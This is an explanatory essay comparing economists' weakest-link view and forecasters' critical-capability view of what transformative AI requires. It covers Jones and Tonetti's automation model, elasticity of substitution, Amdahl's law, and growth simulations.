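# Does transformative AI require automating every task, or only a few pivotal ones?

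## What do the two views claim?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy or society on the scale of the industrial revolution. Economists and AI forecasters disagree about how much human work AI has to take over before that happens. Many growth economists hold the weakest-link view. They expect large gains only once AI can do all, or nearly all, of the tasks that production needs, because the tasks it cannot do limit the gains from automating the rest. A number of forecasters hold the critical-capability view. They think a few pivotal kinds of work are enough, above all AI research and the coding that goes with it. They argue that an AI that can do that work speeds up its own improvement, and that the improved versions then take over the remaining tasks.

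The two views disagree about whether the world would soon change if an AI could write software better than anyone alive but could not run a clinic, wire a house or win a customer's trust. Someone who holds the weakest-link view would point out that the clinic's booking system becomes nearly free, but patients still wait for a nurse. Someone who holds the critical-capability view would point out that much of the work at an AI company is writing software, and would ask how long it will be before the system's successors can run the clinic too. The coding half of this example is close to real. Charles Jones, a growth economist at Stanford, notes in the slides for his May 2026 talk, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, that Claude Opus 4.5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, does better than any human on Anthropic's own two-hour coding exam.

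### Tasks, jobs and weak links

A task is a unit of work that a person or a machine can do, such as reading a scan. A job is a bundle of tasks, and AI can automate most of them without automating the whole job. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer, said that we should stop training radiologists. There are now more radiologists, and they earn more, which Jones attributes to everything they do besides reading scans. Automating three quarters of a job's tasks can raise the wage for doing the rest, but automating all of them lowers the job's wage, as Jones expects will happen to Uber drivers.

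How much the unautomated tasks matter depends on whether automated ones can substitute for them. Two inputs are substitutes when more of one easily makes up for a shortage of the other, and complements when it does not. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* (2023) illustrates this with an economy that makes only think-pieces and buildings. AI speeds up writing a hundredfold but does not improve construction. Because think-pieces can't replace buildings, people spend more and more of their income on buildings, and the economy may only double in size.

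Economists measure how easily one task can substitute for another with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage by which the ratio of two inputs in use changes when their relative price changes by one percent. If σ is 1 or above, enough of some tasks can make up for a scarcity of others, but if σ is below 1 it cannot, and every task is essential. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) models the US economy with σ below 1. In a simple version of the model with a handful of tasks, even unlimited output of every task but one cannot raise total output above the output of the remaining task, which is called the bottleneck, or weak link.

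People on both sides expect AI systems with jagged capability profiles, meaning they are far above human level at some tasks and below it at others. For example, a system might write excellent code but be unable to wire a house. The two sides disagree about whether such a system could be transformative.

### The weakest-link view

The idea goes back to the economist William Baumol, who observed in the 1960s that when some sectors grow more productive and others do not, the slower ones limit overall growth. In 1993 Michael Kremer developed another version of it, the "O-ring" model, partly inspired by the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded because rubber seals turned brittle in the cold. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied Baumol's idea to AI in 2019. In a talk on that work, Jones (2025) presented AI as the latest form of more than two centuries of automation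 and said that whatever is essential and hard to improve limits its effect on growth. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) similarly concludes that total growth depends less on how fast AI improves than on what else limits the pace.

In its strict form, the view is that every task is essential and that explosive growth comes only when the last one is automated. Explosive growth here means that the growth rate keeps rising until the model gives infinite output at a finite date. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, growth explodes only at that point. It does pick up earlier, though slowly, because automation yields new ideas and those ideas yield more automation. Matt Clancy, quoted in The Gradient, takes a stricter view of invention, saying that unless AI can automate all of it, "we get no acceleration at all".

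The milder form of this view is that transformative AI requires automating nearly all tasks. In the essay with the same title as the talk, Jones (2026) writes that faster growth requires automating "the vast majority of the weak links", and that this requirement delays the large gains. The milder form is easier to defend because someone will always be able to name a task that AI cannot do, and few people would take one such task as proof that the world had not changed.

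In a 2025 paper that Jones and Tonetti discuss, Benjamin Jones suggests that bottlenecks may limit AI's effect on growth even when AI automates research and development, which the other view treats as pivotal.

Jones still expects AI to change the world greatly, but disputes how soon and by what route. Jones opens the essay by saying that AI will likely be the most transformative technology of the modern era. At the end of the slides, Jones asks whether AI will change the world more or less between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020, and answers "much more".

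### The critical-capability view

The British mathematician I. J. Good published the founding argument in 1965, in a passage reproduced in History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*. Good argued that a machine that far surpasses people at every intellectual activity could design better machines, because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity. He concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

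In Good's argument, the intelligence explosion begins with a machine that is already better than people at all thinking. The modern version requires only that AI can do AI research, since that is the work that produces better AI. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 in *From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of Situational Awareness, "We don't need to automate everything—just AI research." The reasoning is that AI researchers read papers, think up experiments, run them and interpret the results, all on a computer, so automating their work requires no robots or hospital trials. Once AI can do this work, the argument goes, companies can run millions of copies of it, and the resulting systems will go on to solve robotics and speed up the other sciences.

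Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought reasons similarly. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* reports his guess that the number of top researchers behind today's biggest innovations may be only in "double digits", so that even thousands of AI copies of comparable skill would be an enormous addition. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes the threshold strictly, as AI that handles the entire development cycle by itself, from choosing the research question to testing the new system. Davidson does not treat the conclusion as settled. *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2025) opens with Aschenbrenner's claim and then builds a growth model in which the answer depends partly on how quickly the returns to further research diminish.

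This view also has a milder form, in which AI needs to do only most of the research. Aschenbrenner expects systems that automate more than 90% of it to triple the pace of progress and then help automate the rest. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, two of the people behind *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario of the arrival of superhuman AI, start with less automation. The first milestone in their *Takeoff Forecast* (2025) is a "superhuman coder", which implements experiments as well as the best engineer, but far faster and more cheaply, while human scientists still decide which experiments to run. They guess that this alone would make progress on AI software about five times as fast, and that superintelligence, AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task, would follow in about a year, with wide error margins. In mid-2026 the group judged in its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that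 events were moving at roughly 70 to 90% of the scenario's speed.

The forecaster Ajeya Cotra, writing at Planned Obsolescence, argues that two pivotal domains, AI research and AI production, set the pace for all other sectors. AI production includes the chips, the factories that make them, the power plants and everything else that goes into building and running AI. Cotra would count AI research as fully automated if the leading company could dismiss its whole technical staff and lose less than a quarter of its speed.

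### How far the views conflict

The forecasters accept that bottlenecks matter. Aschenbrenner calls the economists' model of them correct, and grants that if AI automates 70% of something, the other 30% soon becomes the constraint. But the forecasters argue that AI research is one small part of the economy, and that it may run without people even while people still do other work, such as cutting hair.

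The critical-capability view is therefore also a weakest-link argument, but it applies to AI research rather than the whole economy. AI must still do nearly all the tasks in AI research before progress speeds up dramatically. Proponents also claim that AI research depends little on tasks outside it, and that its products will soon take over those tasks as well. An economist can accept that bottlenecks matter and that AI research can be automated, and still reject either of these claims.

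Both views could also be true. The big economic gains might not come until AI can do nearly every task, and automated AI research might get AI to that point in two years. *AI 2027* roughly follows this pattern. In Astral Codex Ten's summary, *Introducing AI 2027*, coding agents speed up AI research in 2027, superintelligence arrives by early 2028, and AI has automated most of the economy by about 2029. Jones, by contrast, speaks of changes that take 30 years instead of five. Much of the disagreement is over how much time passes between automating AI research and automating nearly every task.

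### What "transformative" can mean

Some of the quarrel is about words. People apply "transformative" to at least four different outcomes, and they need not come together.

Economists most often judge whether AI is transformative by the growth rate. The Gradient defines transformative AI by its observed economic impact, and notes that trend growth in income per person in the world's leading economy has never exceeded 3% a year. On this test, AI is transformative if it raises growth far above that rate. Aschenbrenner thinks growth of 30% a year or more is possible. At 30%, an economy doubles in under three years, compared with 35 years at 2%.

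Income can rise a great deal without growth speeding up. US income per person has grown at about 2% a year for 150 years, which compounds to roughly a twentyfold rise. Electricity, engines and antibiotics remade daily life in that time, but none of them visibly changed the growth rate. By the first test, none of them was transformative, which seems too strict. The essay in The Gradient uses the word in both senses, granting that AI can be "transformative" in the way the internet was while arguing that transformative AI is very hard to achieve.

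A third sense concerns the pace of science. Aschenbrenner imagines AI systems compressing a century of research and development into years. Some of the benefit might barely show up in GDP. Conversable Economist accepts that AI will have a modest effect on growth for a decade or two, but raises the possibility that AI-based research will give the average person alive today several more decades of healthy life, which could matter more to people than the growth.

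The last sense is power, including the power to do harm. Aschenbrenner counts a decisive military advantage among the first results of superintelligence. Jones agrees that the danger may come before the prosperity, because an AI that is superhuman only at software engineering could help someone hack the financial system.

Suppose AI does all AI research and can break into any undefended military network, while clinics, building sites and courts work much as before and economic growth is 3%. Aschenbrenner would say that the transformation has happened, but by the test in The Gradient it has not, though both could agree on every fact about the situation. Cotra warns that changing the definition of powerful AI can also double or triple the median forecast of how long it will take, for people who expect it within a few years.

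### The two questions that decide it

Even for a given outcome, the two views disagree about how much it depends on the tasks AI leaves undone, and how fast AI will come to do them.

The remaining tasks can delay transformative AI for long only if they are both essential and slow to automate. If the economy needs little of them, AI can be transformative even if people keep doing them. If they are essential but AI learns to do them within a year or two, the delay will be short. Economists have mostly studied whether these tasks are essential, while forecasters have mostly studied how soon AI will be able to do them, which may be why each side so often finds the other's arguments irrelevant. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes the disagreement largely to weak links, and highlights Jones and Tonetti's startling result that output is only 4% higher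 by 2040 in their scenario where AI continues the historical pattern of automation.

In their faster scenario, the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry has, and growth reaches 13% a year by 2040. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) disagrees on the second question. It forecasts growth of at least 30% by 2040, on the grounds that automation will come earlier than Jones is willing to imagine.

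*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) collected forecasts from economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the general public. The experts disagreed mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and much less about how fast AI would progress. Asked to assume rapid progress, they forecast economic growth of around 4% a year. In that scenario AI surpasses people at many cognitive and physical tasks, but there may still be plenty of weak links, the tasks AI can't do that hold back output. Growth of 4% is roughly what the weakest-link view implies for such a scenario, and the forecast leaves open how fast the economy would grow once AI could do the remaining tasks.

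## Why can a few unautomated tasks hold back all the gains?

The simplest version of the bottleneck argument comes from computing. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that adding processors speeds up only the part of a program that the processors can share. Suppose a program takes 100 minutes to run, and extra processors can speed up 95 of those minutes. Making that part ten times faster cuts the run to 14.5 minutes, and making it a thousand times faster cuts it to just over five. The other five minutes remain however many processors are added, so the program can never run more than 20 times as fast. In general, if a share s of the running time becomes instantaneous, the whole program runs 1/(1−s) times as fast, a rule engineers call Amdahl's law.

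Speeding up the slow part also matters more as everything else gets faster. At the start, halving the five-minute part would save 2.5% of the running time, but once the other 95 minutes are gone, halving it would double the program's speed.

### When one bad step spoils the product

*The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) applies reasoning similar to Amdahl's law to quality instead of time. In its model, a product requires several tasks, and a worker's skill at a task is the share of the product's full value that remains, on average, when that worker does it. A skill of 0.95 can mean a 95% chance of doing the task perfectly and a 5% chance of ruining the product. The model multiplies the skills together, so ten tasks at 0.95 each leave about 60% of the full value, and a skill of zero at any one task leaves nothing. Adding workers doesn't make up for low skill. For example,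 two mediocre chefs cannot replace one good one.

Because the skills multiply, improving one task is worth more when the others are done well. If nine tasks are at 0.9, raising the tenth from 0.8 to 0.9 adds about four percentage points of the product's full value. If the nine are perfect, the same improvement adds ten points. A firm whose machines do nine steps flawlessly therefore has more reason to pay for a good person at the tenth.

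Quality has a maximum, though, since nobody can fit a car's brakes better than perfectly. Growth economists need a formula that works for quantities, which have no maximum, because AI might produce a million times more of some things.

### Why total output stays finite

Jones and Tonetti use what economists call a constant-elasticity production function, in which σ stays the same however much of each task the economy does:

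Y = (α₁Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + α₂Y₂^((σ−1)/σ) + …)^(σ/(σ−1))

Y is total output, Y₁, Y₂ and so on are the amounts of each task, and each α is a weight for how important the task is. The formula is easiest to read at σ = 0.5, where both exponents equal −1 and it becomes:

1/Y = α₁/Y₁ + α₂/Y₂ + …

The sum on the right works like the running time of Amdahl's program. Each task adds a term, and the bigger the sum, the smaller the output. Doing vastly more of the first task shrinks its term towards zero but leaves the other terms unchanged, so the sum can't reach zero and Y can't grow without limit.

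The same is true at any σ below 1, because the exponent (σ−1)/σ is then negative, and an infinite quantity raised to a negative power is zero. If σ is above 1, the exponent is positive, and an infinite quantity of one task is enough to make total output infinite.

Jones and Tonetti treat people and machines as perfect substitutes within each task, so firms use whichever is cheaper. Substitution is hard only between tasks. As Jones puts it, computers invert matrices at lightning speed, but people must still decide which matrix to invert.

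### How large the gain is

The size of the gain depends on the cost share of the tasks that AI takes over, meaning the fraction of total spending that goes to them. In a competitive market, a task's cost share equals its term's share of the sum inside the brackets. If AI makes tasks with a combined cost share s infinitely productive, their terms drop to zero and 1−s of the sum remains. Raising that to the power σ/(σ−1), as the production function requires, gives new output as a multiple of old:

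Y(new)/Y(old) = (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

At σ = 0.5 the outer exponent is 1, and the formula is exactly Amdahl's law.

Software accounts for about 2% of US GDP. Unlimited free software would therefore raise output by about 2% at σ = 0.5, and by less than 1% at σ = 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer. They also consider a case where AI automates half of all paid work, worth about a third of GDP, which they use to represent all cognitive work. Output then rises by about 19% at σ = 0.3 (they report 18%). If AI automates tasks worth 95% of GDP, output rises 3.6-fold at σ = 0.3 and 20-fold at σ = 0.5.

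| Cost share of the tasks AI takes over | Output at σ = 0.3 | Output at σ = 0.5 | Output at σ = 0.75 | Output at σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times | infinite |
| One third | 1.19 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times | infinite |
| One half | 1.35 times | 2 times | 8 times | infinite |
| 90% | 2.7 times | 10 times | 1,000 times | infinite |
| 95% | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times | infinite |
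| 99% | 7.2 times | 100 times | 1,000,000 times | infinite |

At σ = 1, unlimited software alone would make output infinite.

Much of the gain comes from the last tasks. Each time the share of tasks left to automate halves, output grows by the same factor, which is 2 at σ = 0.5 and about 1.35 at σ = 0.3. Going from 98% to 99% automation therefore raises output by the same factor as going from 0% to 50%. Automating the final 1% takes output from a finite number to infinity.

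The gain from automation depends heavily on σ. Moving from 0.3 to 0.5 raises the gain from cognitive automation from 19% to 50%. Jones and Tonetti base their value on estimates of how easily the economy substitutes capital for labour. In a review of that literature, Gechert and colleagues (2022) argue for an average of 0.3, while Young (2025) finds 0.4 to 0.5, and Oberfield and Raval (2021) find 0.5 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat these figures as upper limits on σ, because they include the economy's ability to switch tasks from people to machines. All of them are well below 1, but they describe past machines.

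Jones has also published a more pessimistic calculation, reported by Conversable Economist (2026). In it, AI replaces all cognitive labour, which Jones counts as half of all inputs, but GDP rises by only 19%. The formula gives that result at σ = 0.2, the value that Bayesian Investor cites from Jones's work.

These calculations hold the output of every other task fixed, so they leave out what displaced workers do next. If those workers moved into the remaining human tasks, doubled the labour there, and were as good at the work as the people already doing it, the same production function at σ = 0.3 would give a gain of about 48% instead of 19%. Displaced lawyers can't easily become electricians, so the true gain is probably somewhere between the two.

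A finite gain can also be very large. At the usual 2% a year, US income per person takes about 65 years to rise 3.6-fold. If AI took over 95% of tasks and delivered that gain within a decade, growth would average almost 14% a year. Most people would call that transformative, even with people still doing one task in twenty. Under the formula, output can't become infinite while some essential tasks remain unautomated, but there is no limit on how fast the gains from the other tasks can arrive.

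### The Baumol effect

As some tasks get cheaper, spending shifts to the ones that don't. Suppose the elasticity of substitution, σ, is 0.3 and the price of an automated task halves relative to everything else. Relative use of that task then rises by only about 23%, so relative spending on it falls by nearly 40%. This shift, called the Baumol effect, explains why agriculture has become a tiny part of rich economies while producing more food than ever.

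The shift slows overall growth because a sector's contribution depends on its share of spending. If half of spending goes to a sector growing at 10% a year and the rest goes to one that isn't growing, the economy grows at 5%. Once the fast sector's share has fallen to a tenth, the economy grows at 1%, even though the fast sector is still growing at 10%.

Jones and Tonetti report that the share of US business income paid to computers rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%, even though computing power has grown enormously. Jones (2025), in *AI and Economic Growth*, suggests that AI could follow the same path, with its share of income falling because it becomes so cheap, even as it is used everywhere. Whatever remained scarce would command the high prices.

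Automation also works against the Baumol effect. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, describe how automating new tasks raises machines' share of income, while the falling price of the tasks machines already do lowers it. The long-run outcome depends on whether every task is eventually automated.

### Three ways automation could end

Suppose first that machines never learn to do some essential tasks. Jones and Tonetti list tasks that people may keep doing for at least several more decades, such as helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class. If such tasks make up 5% of the total and are never automated, output rises a great deal while machines take over the other 95%, and then growth slows. Eventually the economy grows only as fast as people get better at the remaining work.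 Jones and Tonetti assume that people improve by 0.5% a year, a figure they chose by introspection. At that rate, an almost fully automated economy would eventually grow more slowly than today's.

If machines can do every task, growth explodes instead. Wages rise until machines are cheaper than workers at every remaining task, and production then needs only machines. Machines make more machines and keep improving, with no fixed supply of workers to hold them back. The model leaves out land, minerals and energy, so in reality something other than labor would limit growth. Conversable Economist points out that AI will not create more land.

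In a middle case, the share of tasks done by people keeps shrinking towards zero without reaching it. Aghion and colleagues work through an example in which machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year. The same number of workers is spread over fewer and fewer tasks, so the labour available for each one rises at a steady rate, and so does the economy's output. Capital's share of income levels off at about a third. People earn the rest, even though they do an ever smaller fraction of the tasks, because their tasks cost more than the automated ones.

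Jones and Tonetti construct examples of this middle course in which growth stays finite and others in which it explodes, depending on how strongly new ideas speed up further automation.

### Automating invention

The argument so far has been about machines that produce goods and services, but it can also apply to automating research, which is the focus of the critical-capability view. Aghion and colleagues find that if invention also consists of essential tasks, the ones that people still do can prevent an explosion in ideas just as they do in goods, even though new ideas improve everything else.

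In *What if we could automate invention?*, Clancy explains the result by comparing technological progress to climbing a staircase. Each step is a fixed advance in technology and takes twice as much work from inventors as the one before. If people do all the inventing and their number doubles every century, civilisation climbs one step a century.

Now suppose that robots do all of the work, and that each step lets the economy build ten times as many robots. Each step takes twice as much work as the last, so with ten times as many robots it takes a fifth of the time. A step that took 100 years would be followed by steps of 20 years, four years and less than one year. But even complete automation doesn't guarantee this acceleration. If each step less than doubled the number of robots, the work required would grow faster than the workforce, and progress would slow.

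Clancy assumes that under partial automation, machines take over 2.3% of the remaining research tasks each year, and the people who did those tasks move to the ones that are left. Together with population growth of 0.7%, this raises the labour on each remaining task by 3% a year. The labour therefore doubles, and civilisation climbs a step, about every 23 years. This is more than four times as fast as with no automation, but the pace stays the same whether machines do 1% of the research or 99%. Clancy compares it to a class project where no one can leave until everyone has finished, however quickly the best students do their part.

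This result is weaker than it may sound, because the constant pace of growth follows from Clancy's assumption that automation proceeds at a constant rate. Clancy notes that an unusually large leap in automation would bring an unusually large leap in growth. In Jones and Tonetti's model, the rate of automation rises over time, so growth picks up before the last task is automated. Someone who holds the critical-capability view can accept Clancy's arithmetic and still argue that AI research will make the rate of automation rise sharply.

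### What the model takes for granted

Jones and Tonetti's model has a fixed list of tasks that people have always had to do in some form. Tilling the soil is one, though the method has changed from hand tools to an ox and plough to a GPS-guided tractor. Repairing a computer is harder to fit on the list. Jones and Tonetti point out that where every task is essential, adding new ones could easily reduce output, because each is another possible weak link. Aghion and colleagues discuss a model by Acemoglu and Restrepo that does allow new tasks. In that model, researchers can invent tasks as fast as they automate old ones, so the automated fraction stays the same.

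Bayesian Investor also identifies the fixed list of tasks as an assumption, and doubts that everything on it matters for growth. Professional sport and dementia care might stay human without holding back an economy that is building factories and robots. Bayesian Investor expects weak links to remain after about 2030, but mostly in things like energy. It argues that σ will stop mattering once the weak links no longer involve human labour. This goes too far, because the same formula would apply to a shortage of energy. But an energy bottleneck might be much easier to relieve than a labour shortage, because machines can build power plants but can't add to the supply of people.

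Every task in the model also remains essential, however cheap and plentiful the others become. A firm in the model can hire more people for a task AI can't do, or pay them more, but it can't redesign its product to eliminate the task. To the extent that real firms can, the remaining tasks limit the gains less than the model implies.

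## What does past automation say about how long bottlenecks last?

How long the remaining tasks hold back growth depends on how quickly machines take them over. The most detailed estimate for the past comes from Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future AI*, which the National Bureau of Economic Research issued as a working paper in November 2026. In the March 2026 draft, they estimate that machines did 33% of the tasks in the US private business sector in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. On average, machines took over about 1.7% of the tasks people were still doing each year. At that pace, machines would take about 41 years to take over half of the remaining tasks, and about 170 years to get from 81% automation to 99%.

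The pace of automation has been fairly steady since 1950. Computers and the internet didn't raise it, and it has slowed slightly since 2000. Some industries have automated faster. In computer and electronics manufacturing, machines took over 4.2% of the remaining tasks each year between 1987 and 2017, a rate that halves the remaining tasks in about 17 years. In retail, the rate was 1.6%.

### Counting the automated tasks

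No statistical agency counts automated tasks, so Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, which searches for sources and writes a report on them, to estimate automation. The tool listed 100 to 150 essential tasks for each sector, such as attaching tyres or managing the factory. Each task had to be one that people could do in principle and that the industry needed both in 1950 and today. The tool then estimated what percentage of each task machines did in each decade, and Jones and Tonetti averaged the estimates, giving every task the same weight.

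They call this measurement "heroic" and planned to repeat it many times to obtain error margins. It was certainly rough. In their instructions for the car industry, they tell ChatGPT to consider what fraction of farms had automated each task, evidently a leftover from the version for agriculture. The list also leaves out work that didn't exist in 1950, so if people do most of that newer work, the economy is less automated than the 81% figure suggests.

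### Whether other work can make up for the missing tasks

Slow automation would matter little if plenty of automated work could make up for scarce human work. Most published estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour are below 1, which suggests that it can't. The fall in computers' share of business income since 2000 also suggests this. A chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, and if cheap computing could easily replace other inputs, firms would have spent a growing share of their money on it.

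The fall is stronger evidence because it happened even as firms kept finding new tasks for computers, which by itself pushes the share up. New uses seem to have had the larger effect for a while in the late 1990s, when the share rose. AI may bring another such period. The figures come from data published in December 2024, before much of the current boom in building data centres.

Substitution may also be easier while a technology is still spreading. In *AI, scale and task-based theories of automation*, Lashkari, Li and colleagues model how US firms adopt computer vision. A firm has to pay to train the AI for a task before it saves any money, so adoption pays off sooner at large scale. The model projects that 23% of firms, with 60% of employment, will have automated by 2035. The elasticity of substitution between AI and labour starts above 1 and later falls below it, so labour's share of income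 first drops and then recovers. This is compatible with Jones and Tonetti's σ of 0.3, because the computer-vision elasticity includes the effect of firms handing tasks over to AI and their σ does not.

### Where past growth came from

Growth in total factor productivity (TFP) is the part of output growth that more labour and capital don't explain. It averaged 1.2% a year in the US private business sector between 1950 and 2023. Jones and Tonetti ask how much of that growth came from automation. One of their answers is none, because a firm hands a task to a machine once the machine costs no more than the worker, and so saves nothing at the moment of the switch. The gain comes later, as the machine keeps improving and the worker mostly doesn't. They compare this to the contribution new companies make to growth. Google contributed little in its first year but a great deal since.

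To measure the later gain, they split TFP growth into two parts:

TFP growth = b + s × m

Here b is the baseline, which combines people getting better at their tasks with any improvement that helps every task, s is the machines' share of income, and m is how much faster machines improve than people.

Separating b from m requires an assumption about which tasks machines take over first. Jones and Tonetti assume that labour costs for these tasks are, on average, higher than for tasks overall. They defend this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that what people find hard, such as chess or complex mathematics, tends to be easy for machines, while walking and seeing are easy for people and hard for machines. People are slow at the tasks they find hard, so the tasks that machines can do soonest also use a lot of labour.

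When machines take over a task, workers can spread out over the remaining tasks, which raises productivity even if nobody has become better at anything. Labour-augmenting productivity grew by 2.3% a year. At σ = 0.3, automating 1.7% of the remaining tasks a year contributes about 2.4 points, enough to explain all of that growth. The baseline b is therefore −0.1% a year or lower. Machines receive about 35% of income, so to produce TFP growth of 1.2%, they must have improved at least 3.6 points a year faster than people. In the five industries that Jones and Tonetti also study, the gap is at least 3.2 points.

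A baseline near zero is plausible even though schooling expanded enormously over these seven decades, because the official TFP figures already exclude the effect of better education. Jones and Tonetti think a graduate today would probably be only slightly better than one in 1950 at writing essays or inverting matrices without a computer.

They then imagine that automation had stopped in 1950. Machines keep improving as fast as they really did, but only at the tasks they already performed. Those tasks become so cheap that machines' share of income falls to almost nothing by 2023, compared with 42% in reality, and further improvement in them hardly matters. TFP growth falls by at least 1.0 of its 1.2 percentage points, or 87% before rounding. In agriculture, it falls by 28%. Stopping automation in 1987 reduces TFP growth by 57% in the car industry, 50% in retail and software, and 20% in computers.

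This is good evidence for the weakest-link view, if the numbers are right. Over 70 years, machines that improved rapidly at a fixed set of tasks would have produced little growth. Most of the growth that occurred depended on moving machines into new tasks. Jones and Tonetti acknowledge that the true loss might be smaller, because research effort would presumably have shifted. Inventors who couldn't automate any more tasks might have found better ways to help people do them.

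### How firm the numbers are

The results for the private business sector change a good deal with the assumptions:

| Assumption | Baseline growth, at most | Machines' lead over people, at least | TFP growth lost if automation had stopped in 1950, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.1 | 0.4% a year | 2.2 points | 57% |
| σ = 0.3 (preferred) | −0.1% a year | 3.6 points | 87% |
| σ = 0.5 | −0.9% a year | 6.2 points | 134% |
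| σ = 0.3, automation half as fast | 1.1% a year | 0.1 points | not given |

Automation matters a lot at all three values of σ. A loss of 134% means TFP would have fallen. But σ = 0.5 also implies that people's skills, or the economy's general efficiency, declined by 0.9% a year for 70 years, which is hard to believe. Either σ is lower than 0.5 or ChatGPT overestimated the pace of automation.

Halving the pace of automation weakens the result far more. It means that machines did about 64% of tasks in 2023 instead of 81%, starting from the same 33% in 1950. The machines' lead then almost disappears. Jones and Tonetti don't report the lost growth for this case, but their formula would put the minimum loss at no more than a few percent. That would remove most of the evidence that automation mattered a lot, though it wouldn't prove that it mattered little. An error this large is plausible because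 the estimates come from a chatbot judging things like how much of a factory's management machines did in 1957.

The results also changed between drafts. In January 2026 Jones and Tonetti put the machines' lead at 5 points or more, using a slightly different definition, and by March they had cut it to 3. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), which summarizes a webinar they gave in February, put automation's contribution to past growth at around half, while the March draft put it at 87%. The conclusion that machines improve faster than people stayed the same throughout, but the exact figures deserve little trust.

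### Two simulations of the future

Jones and Tonetti use these estimates to simulate the coming decades. In their model, a fixed share of output goes to research, which produces ideas that improve machines a lot and people a little. Better machines take over more tasks, which raises output and therefore research funding. Weak links slow each step of this loop, because both goods and ideas depend on the tasks that people still do.

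In the first simulation, AI continues the historical pattern, with machines improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth in income per person rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and income in 2060 is 13% higher than if growth had stayed at 2%. That 13% was 19% in Jones's slides from February and 15% in the slides from May, so the result has been fairly stable. Whether machines can eventually do every task hardly matters for the next 75 years, because an economy in which people keep 3% of the tasks forever follows almost the same path over that period as one that automates everything.

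In the second simulation, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and nears 10% by 2040. In the May slides it reaches 13%. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 if machines can do every essential task. By 2040, while people are still doing some of the work, income is about 2.4 times its trend level, which most people would call transformative. These dates are somewhat early because the simulation starts in 2020 with growth already at twice its historical rate.

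Whether growth eventually explodes depends on how strongly the loop feeds itself. Jones and Tonetti measure this with a number, Φ, which is roughly:

Φ ≈ (p + x/(1−σ)) / g

People improve at a rate p, set at 0.5% a year. Machines take over a share x of the remaining tasks each year, and total output initially grows at a rate g of about 3% a year. Growth explodes if Φ is above 1 and settles at a steady rate if Φ is below 1. In the first simulation, Φ is 0.95, and growth would eventually settle at 19% a year, but only after a very long time. In the second, Φ is about 2.

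The first simulation is so close to the threshold for explosive growth that raising σ from 0.3 to 0.5 in the formula lifts Φ to 1.3 and crosses it. But by Jones and Tonetti's rough rule for dating an explosion, a Φ of 1.3 puts it more than 160 years away. A model can therefore predict explosive growth that nobody alive today will see. The speed of automation makes a much bigger difference. The two simulations use the same σ but diverge within a decade.

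Jones and Tonetti regard the two simulations as extremes and expect the truth to be a mix of them. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) also expect something in between. They think growth above 10% is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and that 4% to 5% is a more reasonable expectation, even though they agree with technologists that an explosion in AI's capabilities is already under way.

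### Whether innovation would target the bottlenecks

In the model, a new idea improves machines at every task. Coey objects that, in practice, strong incentives would steer innovation towards the bottleneck tasks. By Jones and Tonetti's figures, people did 67% of the tasks in 1950 and earned 65% of business income, or about 1% of the income for each percent of the tasks. By 2023 they did 19% of the tasks and earned 58% of the income, or about 3% for each percent of the tasks. The payoff from automating a typical remaining task had therefore roughly tripled relative to the size of the economy, but automation went no faster. Perhaps the remaining tasks became harder to automate about as fast as the reward for automating them grew. Inventors have presumably always worked on expensive bottlenecks, so the historical pace already includes their efforts. Coey's objection succeeds only if AI also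 makes those tasks easier to automate, which is possible but needs separate evidence.

Coey's second objection, that the model has no separate loop in which AI improves AI, is harder to answer. The model treats all ideas alike, and research uses the same mix of goods and services as everything else, so the shortage of nurses and electricians holds back AI research as much as it holds back hospitals and building sites. An AI company that automated all its own research while the rest of the economy stayed the same could not exist in this model. The simulations therefore can't count as evidence against the critical-capability view, because they rule out its central mechanism. Adding the loop would still leave the weak links in place, however. Improving AI at tasks that machines already do brings diminishing gains, so faster AI research would transform the economy only if it also sped up the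 automation of other tasks.

Coey also doubts that AI will leave the relationship between research effort and new ideas unchanged. Jones and Tonetti assume that when the stock of ideas doubles, the same research effort yields only a quarter as many new ones. AI might reduce this drop by helping scientists find and combine earlier work. If the yield only halved, Φ in the slower simulation would rise from 0.95 to about 1.4, and growth would eventually explode. By the same rough rule, though, the explosion would still be more than a century away.

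Two more of Coey's suggestions would relieve the shortage of human labour directly. One is to add digital workers, whose numbers grow with investment in AI, to the model. In a sense the model already includes them, because a machine that can do a task replaces the person doing it. But it has no point at which one new technology takes over a large part of all office work at once. Adding digital workers might change that, though they still couldn't do physical work such as wiring a house.

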